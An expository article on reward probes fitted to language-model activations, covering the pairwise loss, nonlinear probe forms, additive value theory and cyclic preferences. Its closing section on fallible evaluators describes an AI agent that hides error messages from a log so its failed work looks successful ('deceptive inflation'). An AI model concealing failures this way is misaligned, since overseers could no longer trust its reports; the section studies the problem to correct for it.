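# Linear and nonlinear reward probes for learning human preferences from model representations

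## What a reward probe is and how it is trained

A reward probe is a small function that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and returns a number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like a response or behaviour. Researchers fit the function to human judgements, usually about which of two responses is better. They can then use it to pick the best of several responses or to train a model to produce higher-scoring ones. Most reward probes are linear, with one weight for each coordinate of the activations. Whether a linear probe is enough depends on how the network represents the things people care about and how people weigh them against each other.

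The activations come from a large pretrained network, the backbone, which is usually a language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, often several thousand numbers long, for every token. That vector is the model's representation of the text up to that token, also called its activations or hidden state. The individual numbers are unlabeled, but a small function called a probe can often recover properties of the text from them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) describes a probe as a lightweight classifier or regressor for some target property, trained on frozen activations. "Frozen" means that the backbone's weights stay fixed while the researcher fits the probe. The target property might be whether a film review is positive, for example, and for a reward probe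 it is approval.

A reward probe needs a single vector h for each response. Common choices are the hidden state at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole response, and the average of the hidden states over all tokens.

Training a reward probe also requires labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) found in early experiments that people are poor at giving consistent scores on an absolute scale. Researchers therefore usually collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset consists of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) fits and tests linear reward probes on 40,000 of these pairs.

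### From activations to a preference probability

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations:

r = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here d is the width of the representation and w is the list of weights to learn. Something has to connect these rewards to people's choices, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to learn rewards for game-playing and robotics. The chance that a person prefers A to B is

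P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives the second form. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

For example, a probe on a representation with three coordinates could have weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3). Response A has activations (2, 1, 0) and response B has (1, 3, 1).

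- r_A = 0.8·2 − 0.5·1 + 0.3·0 = 1.1
- r_B = 0.8·1 − 0.5·3 + 0.3·1 = −0.4
- r_A − r_B = 1.5
- P(A over B) = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82

The probe gives A an 82% chance of being the preferred response, which corresponds to a lead of about 260 Elo points.

Training adjusts w so that the choices people actually made become likely. For a pair in which the person chose A, the loss is −log σ(r_A − r_B). In the example it is 0.20. Had the person chosen B, it would be 1.70. Fitting the probe means minimising the sum of these losses over all pairs, often with a penalty on large weights. One step of gradient descent adds to w a multiple of

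(1 − σ(r_A − r_B)) · (h_A − h_B)

which here is 0.18 · (1, −2, −1). With a step size of 1 the weights become (0.98, −0.86, 0.12), and the predicted chance that the person prefers A rises from 82% to 93%. Pairs that the probe already gets right with confidence barely move the weights, because the first factor is then close to zero.

Raters make careless mistakes, even when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the 82% in the example to 79% and caps every prediction at 95%.

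### What the loss can and cannot determine

For a linear probe, r_A − r_B = w·(h_A − h_B), so the loss depends on the two activation vectors only through their difference. Fitting the probe is therefore ordinary logistic regression with h_A − h_B as the input and the person's choice as the outcome. The regression has no intercept, because an intercept would add a bonus to whichever response comes first in the pair.

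A linear probe on differences scores each reply and subtracts one score from the other, so it ranks pairs with the same family of functions as a probe that scores each reply alone. This undermines an argument Kirin made in an earlier version of the same paper. Kirin had argued that the model stores preference as a comparison between two replies, because the probe on differences did far better. The November 2026 version withdraws that evidence and leaves the question open.

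If a coordinate of h has the same value for both responses in every pair, it drops out of the difference between them, and the data can't determine its weight. Careless data preparation can also remove the parts that do differ. Kirin's second version cut long conversations off at the end, which deleted the final replies, the only part where the two members of a pair differ. This made the inputs identical in 7.7% of the held-out pairs.

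The loss also cannot determine the zero point of the reward, because adding the same constant to both rewards leaves their difference unchanged. Adding 5 to both rewards in the example gives 6.1 and 4.6, but the difference is still 1.5 and the probability is still 82%. The same holds for nonlinear probes, whose loss also depends only on r(h_A) − r(h_B). The constant can even differ between prompts, as long as both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A reward of 1.1 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the labels don't support comparing rewards for answers to different questions. Researchers usually fix the zero point by convention. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, rescaled their rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1.

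The missing constant doesn't affect the choice among responses to one prompt, but it can matter when the weights are applied to another representation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), which uses the term "linear reward probe", proposes fitting w on a representation of what a human evaluator saw, then applying the same w to a representation of everything the AI did. A part of w that added the same amount to every reward in the first representation may add varying amounts in the second, in which case the error is no longer constant. Lang and Forré show that the error stays constant if each input's activations add up to the same total, a property that the representations of large pretrained models typically lack.

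The scale of the rewards has a meaning when the labels come from people, because human labels contradict each other. Doubling the rewards in the example would raise the predicted chance that people choose A from 82% to 95%, which is a worse fit if they in fact choose A in about 82% of such cases. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model for a video-game agent and calls the scale arbitrary because training uses only comparisons. That is right for the paper's data, in which a fixed rule generated every label without error. If the probe ranks every pair correctly, doubling all the rewards always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit unless a penalty stops them.

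### Nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can also use products, thresholds or other nonlinear functions of the activations. The table lists the usual forms and their parameter counts for the language model LLaMA-7B, which has a width of 4,096. The counts omit the constant term because the loss doesn't determine it.

| Probe | Reward | Learned numbers at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | w·h | 4,096 |
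| Diagonal quadratic | w·h + Σ uᵢhᵢ² | 8,192 |
| Low-rank quadratic, 8 terms | w·h + Σ αⱼ(uⱼ·h + bⱼ)(vⱼ·h + cⱼ) | 69,656 |
| Full quadratic | w·h + h·Wh | 8,394,752 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 256 units | a·ReLU(Wh + b) | 1,049,088 |
| Kernel model, 10,000 training pairs | Σ αᵢ k(hᵢ, h) | 20,000, plus 20,000 stored vectors |
| 100 decision trees with 31 leaves each | sum of one leaf value per tree | 3,100 leaf values and 3,000 splits |
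| Learned pooling over tokens, one head | Σ aₜ (v·hₜ), with aₜ proportional to exp(q·hₜ) | 8,192 |

Quadratic probes add products of coordinates to the linear probe. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), which builds safety classifiers from polynomials in the activations, the linear probe is the first-order part, and the second-order part, h·Wh, contains every pairwise product. These products let a probe express that one property matters only when another is present. A full quadratic takes much longer to fit than a linear probe. At width 512, Lee and Kondor needed 44 minutes for the quadratic and 38 seconds for the linear probe, and at width 768 the quadratic fit exceeded their computing limit. The low-rank form uses only a few products of weighted sums of the coordinates.

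Lee and Kondor also give a theoretical reason to prefer polynomials. Two networks with identical outputs can have final-layer activations that differ by an invertible linear map and a shift, so the coordinates of a representation are partly arbitrary. After such a change, a linear probe or a full quadratic can reproduce all its old scores with new weights. They prove that, among families of probes that consist of all weighted sums of a finite set of functions, the only ones with this property are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Diagonal quadratics and decision trees lack it because they treat each coordinate separately. This matters for drawing conclusions about what a network represents or for moving a probe between networks, but it is a weak argument against trees if a reward probe only has to produce good scores on one fixed backbone.

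The hidden-layer network forms 256 weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero (the ReLU function) and combines the results in a second weighted sum. A kernel model scores a new response by its similarity k to each training response, so the model grows with the dataset. Decision trees split on thresholds of single coordinates. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) used trees and small networks as reward models on fixed activations of width 2,048. On an ordinary processor, training on 10,000 samples took 8 seconds for the trees and 28 for the network. Training a two-billion-parameter language model as a reward model on the same number of samples took 79 minutes on a graphics processor, even with a method that updates only a small set of added weights.

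Learned pooling changes how the probe combines tokens. Averaging the hidden states and then applying w gives the same number as scoring each token with w and averaging the scores, so a probe on averaged activations is still linear. A learned pooling probe computes the averaging weights aₜ from the activations, which makes the whole function nonlinear even though each token's score is a weighted sum. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses such probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It also tests a version that uses the highest token score instead of an average, so that the rest of a long text does not dilute the score of a short harmful passage. Dilution is also a concern for reward probes, because one false sentence can make a long answer bad.

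The training loss is convex for linear, full quadratic and kernel probes, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and adding a penalty on the weights gives a single best solution. Hidden-layer networks and low-rank quadratics don't have these guarantees. Kramár and colleagues found that results varied widely between random starting points, especially for nonlinear probes, and trained many copies to keep the best.

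The table omits readouts that take both responses at once. For example, Kirin tests a small network g that scores a pair as ½[g(A, B) − g(B, A)]. Swapping the responses flips the sign of the score, as it should, but neither response gets its own score, so the output is not a reward in the sense used here.

### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones

Many reward models in ordinary use also end in a weighted sum. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the language model processes a prompt and a response, and a single linear layer, called the reward head, turns the last token's final hidden state into a score. The reward head has the same formula as a linear probe, r = w·h, and Cheng and colleagues train it with the same pairwise loss. But they also train the language model, which changes what the formula can express.

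A linear probe cannot represent a preference that depends on how two features interact. Suppose the activation h₁ is +1 if a response is detailed and −1 if it isn't, and h₂ is +1 if the user wanted detail and −1 if they didn't. People like a response when the two agree, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) should both score above (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can score them this way, because for any weights w the rewards of the first two sum to zero, as do the rewards of the last two, and the first two would need a higher sum. A quadratic probe can produce this ranking with the single term h₁h₂.

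A fine-tuned backbone solves it too, without any change to the head. Training can alter the earlier layers until one coordinate of h is the product, and a linear head then needs only to put its weight there. The argument is general. If the backbone can compute some reward function at all, it can place the result in one coordinate of its last representation. A linear head on a fine-tuned backbone can therefore express almost any reward, because the backbone supplies the nonlinearity. A linear probe on a frozen backbone can only mix the 4,096 functions that pretraining happened to leave there. (With fewer pairs than coordinates even that is usually enough to fit every label in the training set, so the restriction shows on new data and on large datasets.)

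The phrase "linear reward model" can mean a linear head on either a frozen model or a fine-tuned one, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other. For example, a linear head can work well on a fine-tuned model even if preferences were not linear in the original activations. In *Would I Lie To You?*, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) added a reward head to a model that also generates text. They trained the backbone because they thought its existing hidden states were likely to be suboptimal for computing rewards. They also tried passing the hidden state h through a small nonlinear layer before the weighted sum, and the largest such layer worked best overall.

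Because the backbone is frozen, training a probe doesn't change the model, and researchers can store the activations once and use them to fit hundreds of probes. Scoring a response takes almost no extra compute, since the model already computes the activations when it generates the response.

### From hand-made features to pretrained ones

Linear rewards predate language models and were used in early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) approximated rewards as linear functions when there were too many situations to list. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) made linearity the central assumption. They wrote the reward of a state s as w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features chosen by hand. For driving,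 the features included whether the car had just collided with another and whether it was in the middle lane.

If the reward is linear in the features, the total reward of a way of driving is the sum of its discounted feature totals, weighted by w. A learner that matches an expert's feature totals is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as the expert under any weights of bounded size, so it doesn't need to find the true ones. If the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the loss of performance is at most proportional to the largest deviation from linearity. These guarantees depend on someone having listed the right features.

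Earlier work on learning from preferences assumed that reward was a linear function of hand-coded features, and dealt with tasks that had about four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues wanted to handle Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, so they dropped the hand-coded features and fitted deep neural networks to people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

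Work on text followed in 2019. Böhm and colleagues (*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*) learned a reward for summaries from 2,500 human ratings, using a multilayer network on top of encodings from the language model BERT. Ziegler and colleagues instead started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and initialised the reward as a random linear function of its final embedding. This embedding has 1,280 coordinates, so the new weights made up fewer than two in every million of the network's weights. The researchers then trained the whole network on human comparisons, using 5,000 for style tasks and 60,000 for summaries. Cheng and colleagues based their design directly on this one.

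A linear probe on a frozen backbone learns weights over fixed features, as in the 2004 approach, but the features come from pretraining instead of a designer's list. This method is in current use: *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) puts a linear reward head on frozen representations of images and text. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis in its present form to work from 2022. If it holds for the features that matter to people, a weighted sum of activations can pick out each of them. A linear reward probe also requires people's preferences to be close to a weighted sum of those features.

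## Value theory: when preferences are a weighted sum of features

The two conditions for a linear probe can be written as v = β₁f₁ + … + βₙfₙ, where v is the person's value for a response and the f's are its features, and fᵢ = uᵢ·h for each feature. Substituting one into the other gives

v = (β₁u₁ + … + βₙuₙ)·h

so a probe with weights w = β₁u₁ + … + βₙuₙ scores every response correctly, up to an additive constant.

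Either condition can fail while the other holds. A network might encode truth and confidence as clean directions although people don't simply add them up. Or people might add up features that the network encodes in some tangled form. Probing studies bear on how networks encode features. Whether people's values are sums is an older question, and economists and psychologists worked out most of the theory between 1960 and 1976. (The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A network could encode overall quality as one direction even if neither condition held for the ingredients.)

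### Conditions for additive value

A value function is additive if v(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ), where xᵢ is the level of feature i. Each feature then contributes an amount that doesn't depend on the others. The central condition is preferential independence: if two responses have the same level of some feature, changing that level in both doesn't change which one the person prefers. Write (aᵢ, x) for response x with its i-th feature set to a, and ≽ for "is at least as good as". Then for every feature i, all levels a and b, and all x and y,

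(aᵢ, x) ≽ (aᵢ, y) if and only if (bᵢ, x) ≽ (bᵢ, y)

Every additive value function satisfies preferential independence, because the shared term drops out of the comparison. The converse is harder to prove, and goes back to Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) and to *Foundations of Measurement* (1971) by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) gives a version that combines the two approaches. If at least three features matter, each can vary without gaps, and the person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, then preferential independence guarantees a continuous additive value function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

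With only two features, the person's trade-offs must also be consistent with one another, a requirement called the Thomsen condition. If (x₁, z₂) ~ (z₁, y₂) and (z₁, x₂) ~ (y₁, z₂), then (x₁, x₂) ~ (y₁, y₂), where ~ means the person is indifferent between the two options. This holds under an additive value function because each indifference means the two options have equal value, and adding the two resulting equations cancels the z terms.

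These theorems are more useful for ruling out additivity than for establishing it. One clear reversal of preference refutes additivity, but the assumptions needed to establish it often fail for text, because many features are yes-or-no and some combinations of features never occur. Wakker notes that for finite sets of options, the exact conditions for additivity form an infinite sequence of axioms that nobody can test straightforwardly.

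An additive value function also need not be linear in the raw features. For example, people may like answers of about 200 words and dislike both shorter and longer ones. Length can still enter the sum as its own term v₁(length), but no single weight on length can produce a preference that peaks at 200 words. To capture this preference, a linear probe needs a direction for something like "close to the right length". The distinction disappears for yes-or-no features, since any function of a 0/1 variable can be written as a straight line.

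Preferential independence constrains how options are ranked but not the scale of v. For example, ranking responses by accuracy times clarity gives the same order as ranking them by log accuracy plus log clarity. Reward training also depends on the scale, because under the Bradley–Terry model a difference in reward is the log-odds of a choice. Additivity is therefore a stronger condition here. If two responses differ in only one feature, the odds that people choose one over the other must be the same whatever the shared features are. Debreu's paper already covered such probabilistic choices, along with gambles and options made up of independent factors.

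Decision analysts fix the scale with gambles. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), Fishburn defined independence as indifference between special pairs of gambles. For two features, the person must be indifferent between

- a coin flip between (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂), and
- a coin flip between (x₁, y₂) and (y₁, x₂).

Each level of each feature has the same probability in both gambles. The gambles differ only in which levels occur together, so a person who cares about the combination will prefer one of them. If the person is indifferent between the gambles for all levels, a condition known as additive independence, their utility is a sum.

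Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* built a practical method on a weaker condition, utility independence, under which a person's preferences among gambles over one feature don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. If this holds in both directions for two features, then, as Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, derive,

v = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + k·k₁k₂·v₁v₂

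The constant k measures the interaction. If k is positive, the features are complements, and each is worth more when the other is present. If k is negative, they are substitutes, and if k is zero, v is additive.

In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) considered additive and multiplicative forms the practical choices for four or more features, and thought they could be good approximations even when their assumptions don't hold exactly. In one application from the survey that closely resembles reward modelling, Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it was to land with various combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They fitted a value function for each pilot that included products of the three features, compared it with the pilot's choices in forty pairs of situations, and judged the results satisfactory. Because they chose a form with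 interactions from the start, the study doesn't show whether a plain sum would have done as well.

### Truth and confidence

Preferential independence fails in cases that matter for language models. Let t be 1 if a reply is true and 0 if false, and let c be 1 if its tone is confident and 0 if hesitant. Suppose a person values the four kinds of reply as follows.

| Reply | t | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
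| True and confident | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| True and hesitant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False and hesitant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False and confident | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Confidence makes a true reply more useful and a false one more harmful. Let a probe score replies as r = αt + γc, where t is 1 for a true reply and 0 for a false one, and c is 1 for a confident reply and 0 for a hesitant one. Ranking the confident true reply above the hesitant true one requires α + γ > α, so γ must be positive. Ranking the hesitant false reply above the confident false one requires 0 > γ. No weights satisfy both conditions, and neither a constant term nor more data would help.

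Such a probe can still look fairly accurate overall. With α = 2, it ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly whether γ is −1 or +1, but the error is different in each case. With γ = −1, the probe prefers hesitant truths to confident ones, and with γ = +1, it prefers confident falsehoods to hesitant ones.

The mix of training data determines which error the probe makes. Suppose the two replies in each pair differ only in tone and are either both true or both false. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the confident reply σ(1) = 73% of the time when both are true and σ(−2) = 12% of the time when both are false. A linear probe has a single tone weight, so it fits the average of these rates across the data, and the weight turns positive once more than 62% of the pairs are true. If 80% are true, the probe predicts that people will choose a confident falsehood over a hesitant one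 61% of the time, five times the actual rate of 12%.

A product term removes the problem:

v = t − 2c + 3tc

This gives 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 for the confident true reply, 1 for the hesitant true one, 0 for the hesitant false one and −2 for the confident false one, so the fit is exact. The coefficient 3 is the double difference v(1,1) − v(1,0) − v(0,1) + v(0,0), which is zero for any additive function. The interaction also shows up in Fishburn's gambles. A coin flip between the confident true reply and the hesitant false one has an expected value of 1, while a flip between the other two has an expected value of −0.5, and the gap of 1.5 is half the coefficient.

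If a claim has probability t of being true, confidence adds 3t − 2 to the expected value, so this person wants a confident tone only when t is greater than 2/3.

A linear probe is sufficient if the model already represents "confident and true" as its own direction, separate from the directions for t and c. The product tc is then a third feature, and v is a weighted sum of the three features with weights 1, −2 and 3.

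A different extra feature can give the same four values. Let m be 1 if the tone matches the truth (the reply is true and confident, or false and hesitant) and 0 otherwise. Then v = 2.5t − 0.5c + 1.5m − 1.5. This changes the weight on confidence from −2 to −0.5 and the weight on truth from 1 to 2.5. A feature's weight therefore doesn't measure how much people care about it unless you also know which other features are in the sum.

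### Prompt and reply

Another limit on linear probes comes from the way preferences depend on the prompt. "Yes" is a good reply to "Is Paris in France?" and a bad reply to "Is Paris in Spain?". Write h(x, y) for the activations when the prompt is x and the reply is y, and suppose they are a sum of a part that depends only on the prompt and a part that depends only on the reply:

h(x, y) = a(x) + b(y)

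For two replies y and y′ to the same prompt, a linear probe gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = w·a(x) + w·b(y) − w·a(x) − w·b(y′) = w·(b(y) − b(y′))

The prompt's contribution cancels, so the probe ranks the two replies the same way, and by the same margin, for every prompt. If it scores "Yes" higher for the prompt about France, it also scores "Yes" higher for the prompt about Spain.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales prove that a utility function of two features is additive exactly when changing one feature shifts the utility by an amount that doesn't depend on the other. Here the features are the prompt and the reply, and the reward meets this condition because changing the reply shifts it by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt.

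The cancellation is complete in systems that embed the prompt and the reply separately and concatenate the two vectors. A linear probe on the combined vector can learn that people like polite or detailed replies in general, but it can't learn that a reply should answer the question. A quadratic probe can learn this by multiplying a property of the prompt by a property of the reply, as in the earlier example of users who do or don't want detail.

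A language model that reads the prompt and then the reply isn't restricted in this way. Its attention layers let the representation of each reply token draw on the prompt, which adds a mixed term: h(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + m(x, y). A linear probe's rankings can differ between prompts only through w·m(x, y). For two prompts and two replies, the relevant quantity is

w·[h(x, y) − h(x, y′) − h(x′, y) + h(x′, y′)]

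If this double difference is zero, the probe scores y above y′ by the same margin after both prompts. The coefficient 3 in the truth example is the same kind of double difference. Context-dependent rankings require mixing, but mixing doesn't ensure that the rankings are good. The mixed term also has to contain what people respond to, such as whether the reply is a true answer to the question.

### Preferences without a reward

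The value v = t − 2c + 3tc is nonlinear in t and c, but it is still a single number for each reply, and a nonlinear probe can represent it. Some preferences can't be represented by one number per reply. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the rewards would have to satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A, which is impossible whether the probe that computes them is linear or a large neural network.

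Such cycles can arise when people compare options feature by feature. Suppose three replies have accuracy scores of 90, 93 and 96 and warmth scores of 3, 2 and 1. A reader who ignores accuracy gaps below five points prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the preferred reply is warmer in each pair. But the reader prefers the third to the first, because it is six points more accurate. Abdellaoui and Gonzales list a model that fits this pattern, called the additive difference model. In this model, a person prefers x to y when F₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + Fₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) is positive. In the example, F for accuracy is zero for differences below five points. If every F is a straight line through zero with positive slope, the model reduces to an ordinary additive value function and cannot produce cycles.

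Cycles can also appear in pooled data when each rater is consistent, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. If one rater ranks three replies A > B > C, another B > C > A and the third C > A > B, then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that can represent cycles. It gives each response a vector instead of a number. In two dimensions, the log-odds of preferring i to j are

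s(i over j) = vᵢ₁vⱼ₂ − vᵢ₂vⱼ₁

Swapping i and j flips the sign of the log-odds. If the vectors for A, B and C have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next in a cycle, with log-odds of 0.87, or about 70% of the time. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the formula becomes rᵢ − rⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Larger models sum several of these two-dimensional blocks, and Zhang and colleagues prove that k blocks can reproduce any pattern of log-odds among k responses.

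The researchers tested the general model on four datasets that they had built to contain cycles, for example by ranking instruction-following above honesty, honesty above truthfulness, and truthfulness above instruction-following. The general model reached 100% accuracy on all four, while a Bradley–Terry reward model scored between 50% and 63%. Any reward gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so a reward model can't exceed 67% on a balanced set of such cycles. The experiment confirms that the general model can fit cycles, but it doesn't measure how common they are in people's judgements, because the researchers built the cycles themselves.

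The results on ordinary data are harder to interpret. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general model scored 82.3% and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9% when both were built on a two-billion-parameter language model. With an eight-billion-parameter one, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. The general model also has more outputs and adjusts their scale to the prompt, so the gain may not come from its ability to represent cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train a language model. After three rounds, the general model led to higher win rates against GPT-4-turbo in all four comparisons, but it also led to longer responses. When the win rates were corrected for length, the Bradley–Terry model did better in all four.

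This evidence is a weak reason to give up on rewards, but it does mean that a poor fit to human choices has two possible explanations. The value may depend on combinations of features, which a nonlinear probe can capture. The choices may also be cyclic, and then fitting them requires a model that looks at both responses together or assigns each one a vector instead of a single number.

### Whether richer features make any value linear

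Defenders of linear rewards can answer examples like truth and confidence by adding the missing feature. In reinforcement learning, this is always possible in principle. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) argues that linearity is often not a limitation, because one can define a feature for each possible transition that equals 1 when that transition occurs and 0 otherwise. The weight on each feature is then the reward for that transition. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* uses the same construction to show that its weighted sum of features can represent every classical reward function.

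The number of features needed to represent every reward this way is the number of states squared times the number of actions. A small problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions needs ten million. Text would need one feature for each possible reply, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ replies of 100 tokens. A linear probe on these features would be useless, because a judgement about one reply would give no information about any other. The Option Keyboard, which describes a method for combining learned behaviours, also considers weights that change with the state, r(s) = w(s)·φ(s), and shows that under mild conditions these too can represent every reward. However, the function w(s) can be as complicated as the reward itself.

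A philosophical version of the defence needs fewer features. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?* (2022), treats additivity as a rule for thinking about value: if the value of a whole doesn't equal the sum of the values of its features, we haven't found all the features that matter. One example is a view attributed to Kant, that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Schwarz replies that people getting what they deserve is a further value. The example has the same structure as the one about tone, with virtue in place of truth and happiness in place of confidence, and "getting what one deserves" corresponds to the feature m.

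Schwarz concedes that additivity in this sense is compatible with any assignment of values to complete outcomes, since in the worst case the whole outcome can count as one feature. So it can't be evidence that a linear probe will work. A commenter on the post also raises a technical objection. The theorems that derive a sum from independence assume that one can match any intermediate value by adjusting a single feature. If the happiness of the deserving always mattered more than that of the undeserving, the values of the combined feature would fall into two separate ranges, with none in between. Schwarz accepts that the assumption might fail but suspects that it isn't a serious constraint.

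The defence is therefore right about what is possible, but it leaves open where the features come from. Reward designers often supply them by hand. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) assumes a linear combination and puts any nonlinearity into the features. It does this partly for computational reasons, because its method for narrowing down the weights depends on each answer to a preference question cutting the space of possible weights along a flat boundary. When the features are unknown or the reward isn't linear in them, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests learning features with a neural network and taking the activations of its second-to-last layer.

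When the language model is frozen, a probe depends on pretraining to have supplied the right features, and the number of candidates grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features have 45 pairwise products and 1,013 combinations of two or more, any of which might matter to people. A quadratic probe can make up for a missing product such as "confident and true", but it adds no expressive power if the activations already contain a direction for that product. If the activations carry no information about truth, neither a linear nor a quadratic probe can recover it.

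## Theory of fallible evaluators: what a linear probe guarantees and a nonlinear one loses

Evaluators may also lack the information to judge whether a reply is true. They may rate a false reply highly because they can't detect the error, and a probe that fits such ratings well will reward convincing falsehoods. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré) gives conditions under which a linear probe can still learn the right reward from mistaken ratings. Ratings depend on both what evaluators want and what they think happened, so a researcher who knows how evaluators misread the AI's behaviour can work out what they want.

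Lang and other co-authors had studied the problem earlier in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In one example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent can discard error messages, so a log without errors may follow either a clean run or a concealed failure. The evaluator assigns a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced the log. Training on this evaluator's ratings can lead to "deceptive inflation", in which the agent makes its work look better than it is. It can also lead to "overjustification", in which the agent gives up real value to make its good work visible.

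### Separating values from beliefs

Let ξ be everything the AI did and o the part that the evaluator observed. The vector λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is really present in the behaviour, and ε(o) lists how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. A third vector, R, holds the weight that the evaluator gives to each feature. The value of the behaviour, called its return, is

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ = λ₁(ξ)R₁ + … + λₙ(ξ)Rₙ

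and the evaluator's feedback is

G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

Both formulas use the same R. The framework therefore allows evaluators to be wrong about the facts but assumes they apply their real values to whatever they believe. It does not correct for someone who knows the facts but misjudges how much they matter.

The 2024 model is the special case in which the evaluator assigns probability P(ξ|o) to each behaviour and reports the expected return. Then ε(o) is the average of λ(ξ) under those probabilities, because the return is linear in λ(ξ). The framework allows ε(o) to be any vector, so it also covers an evaluator whose beliefs fit no possible behaviour.

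For example, suppose the software agent's evaluator cares about two features, whether the program works and whether the agent hid a failure, with weights R = (2, −3).

| What the evaluator sees | Believed features ε(o) | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A log with a successful test run | (1, 0) | 2 |
| An empty log | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 |

When the log is empty, the evaluator believes there is a 75% chance that the program works and a 25% chance of a hidden failure. If the agent fails and hides it, the true features are (0, 1) and the return is −3, but the evaluator sees an empty log and gives a rating of 0.75. A reward model trained directly on the ratings would learn to give hidden failures 0.75 as well.

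A researcher who knows the believed features can do better. The first row gives R₁ = 2. The second gives 0.75·2 + 0.25·R₂ = 0.75, so R₂ = −3, which is the right value for a hidden failure even though the evaluator never recognised one.

### When feedback determines the return

The same calculation works without solving for R. Suppose that the true features of some behaviour are a weighted sum of believed features that evaluators have rated:

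λ(ξ) = a₁ε(o₁) + … + aₘε(oₘ)

Taking the weighted sum with R on both sides gives

G(ξ) = ⟨a₁ε(o₁) + … + aₘε(oₘ), R⟩
= a₁⟨ε(o₁), R⟩ + … + aₘ⟨ε(oₘ), R⟩
= a₁G_O(o₁) + … + aₘG_O(oₘ)

The return is the same weighted sum of the feedback. In the example, (0, 1) = 4·(0.75, 0.25) − 3·(1, 0), and 4·0.75 − 3·2 = −3. Only the second step of the proof uses linearity, but the conclusion depends on it.

The converse also holds. If λ(ξ) is not a weighted sum of the rated ε(o)'s, some vector R′ gives zero for every rated observation and a nonzero value for ξ. Adding a multiple of R′ to R leaves all the feedback unchanged but can give ξ any return. The exact coverage condition is therefore that the beliefs people judged must span the behaviours to which the learned reward will apply.

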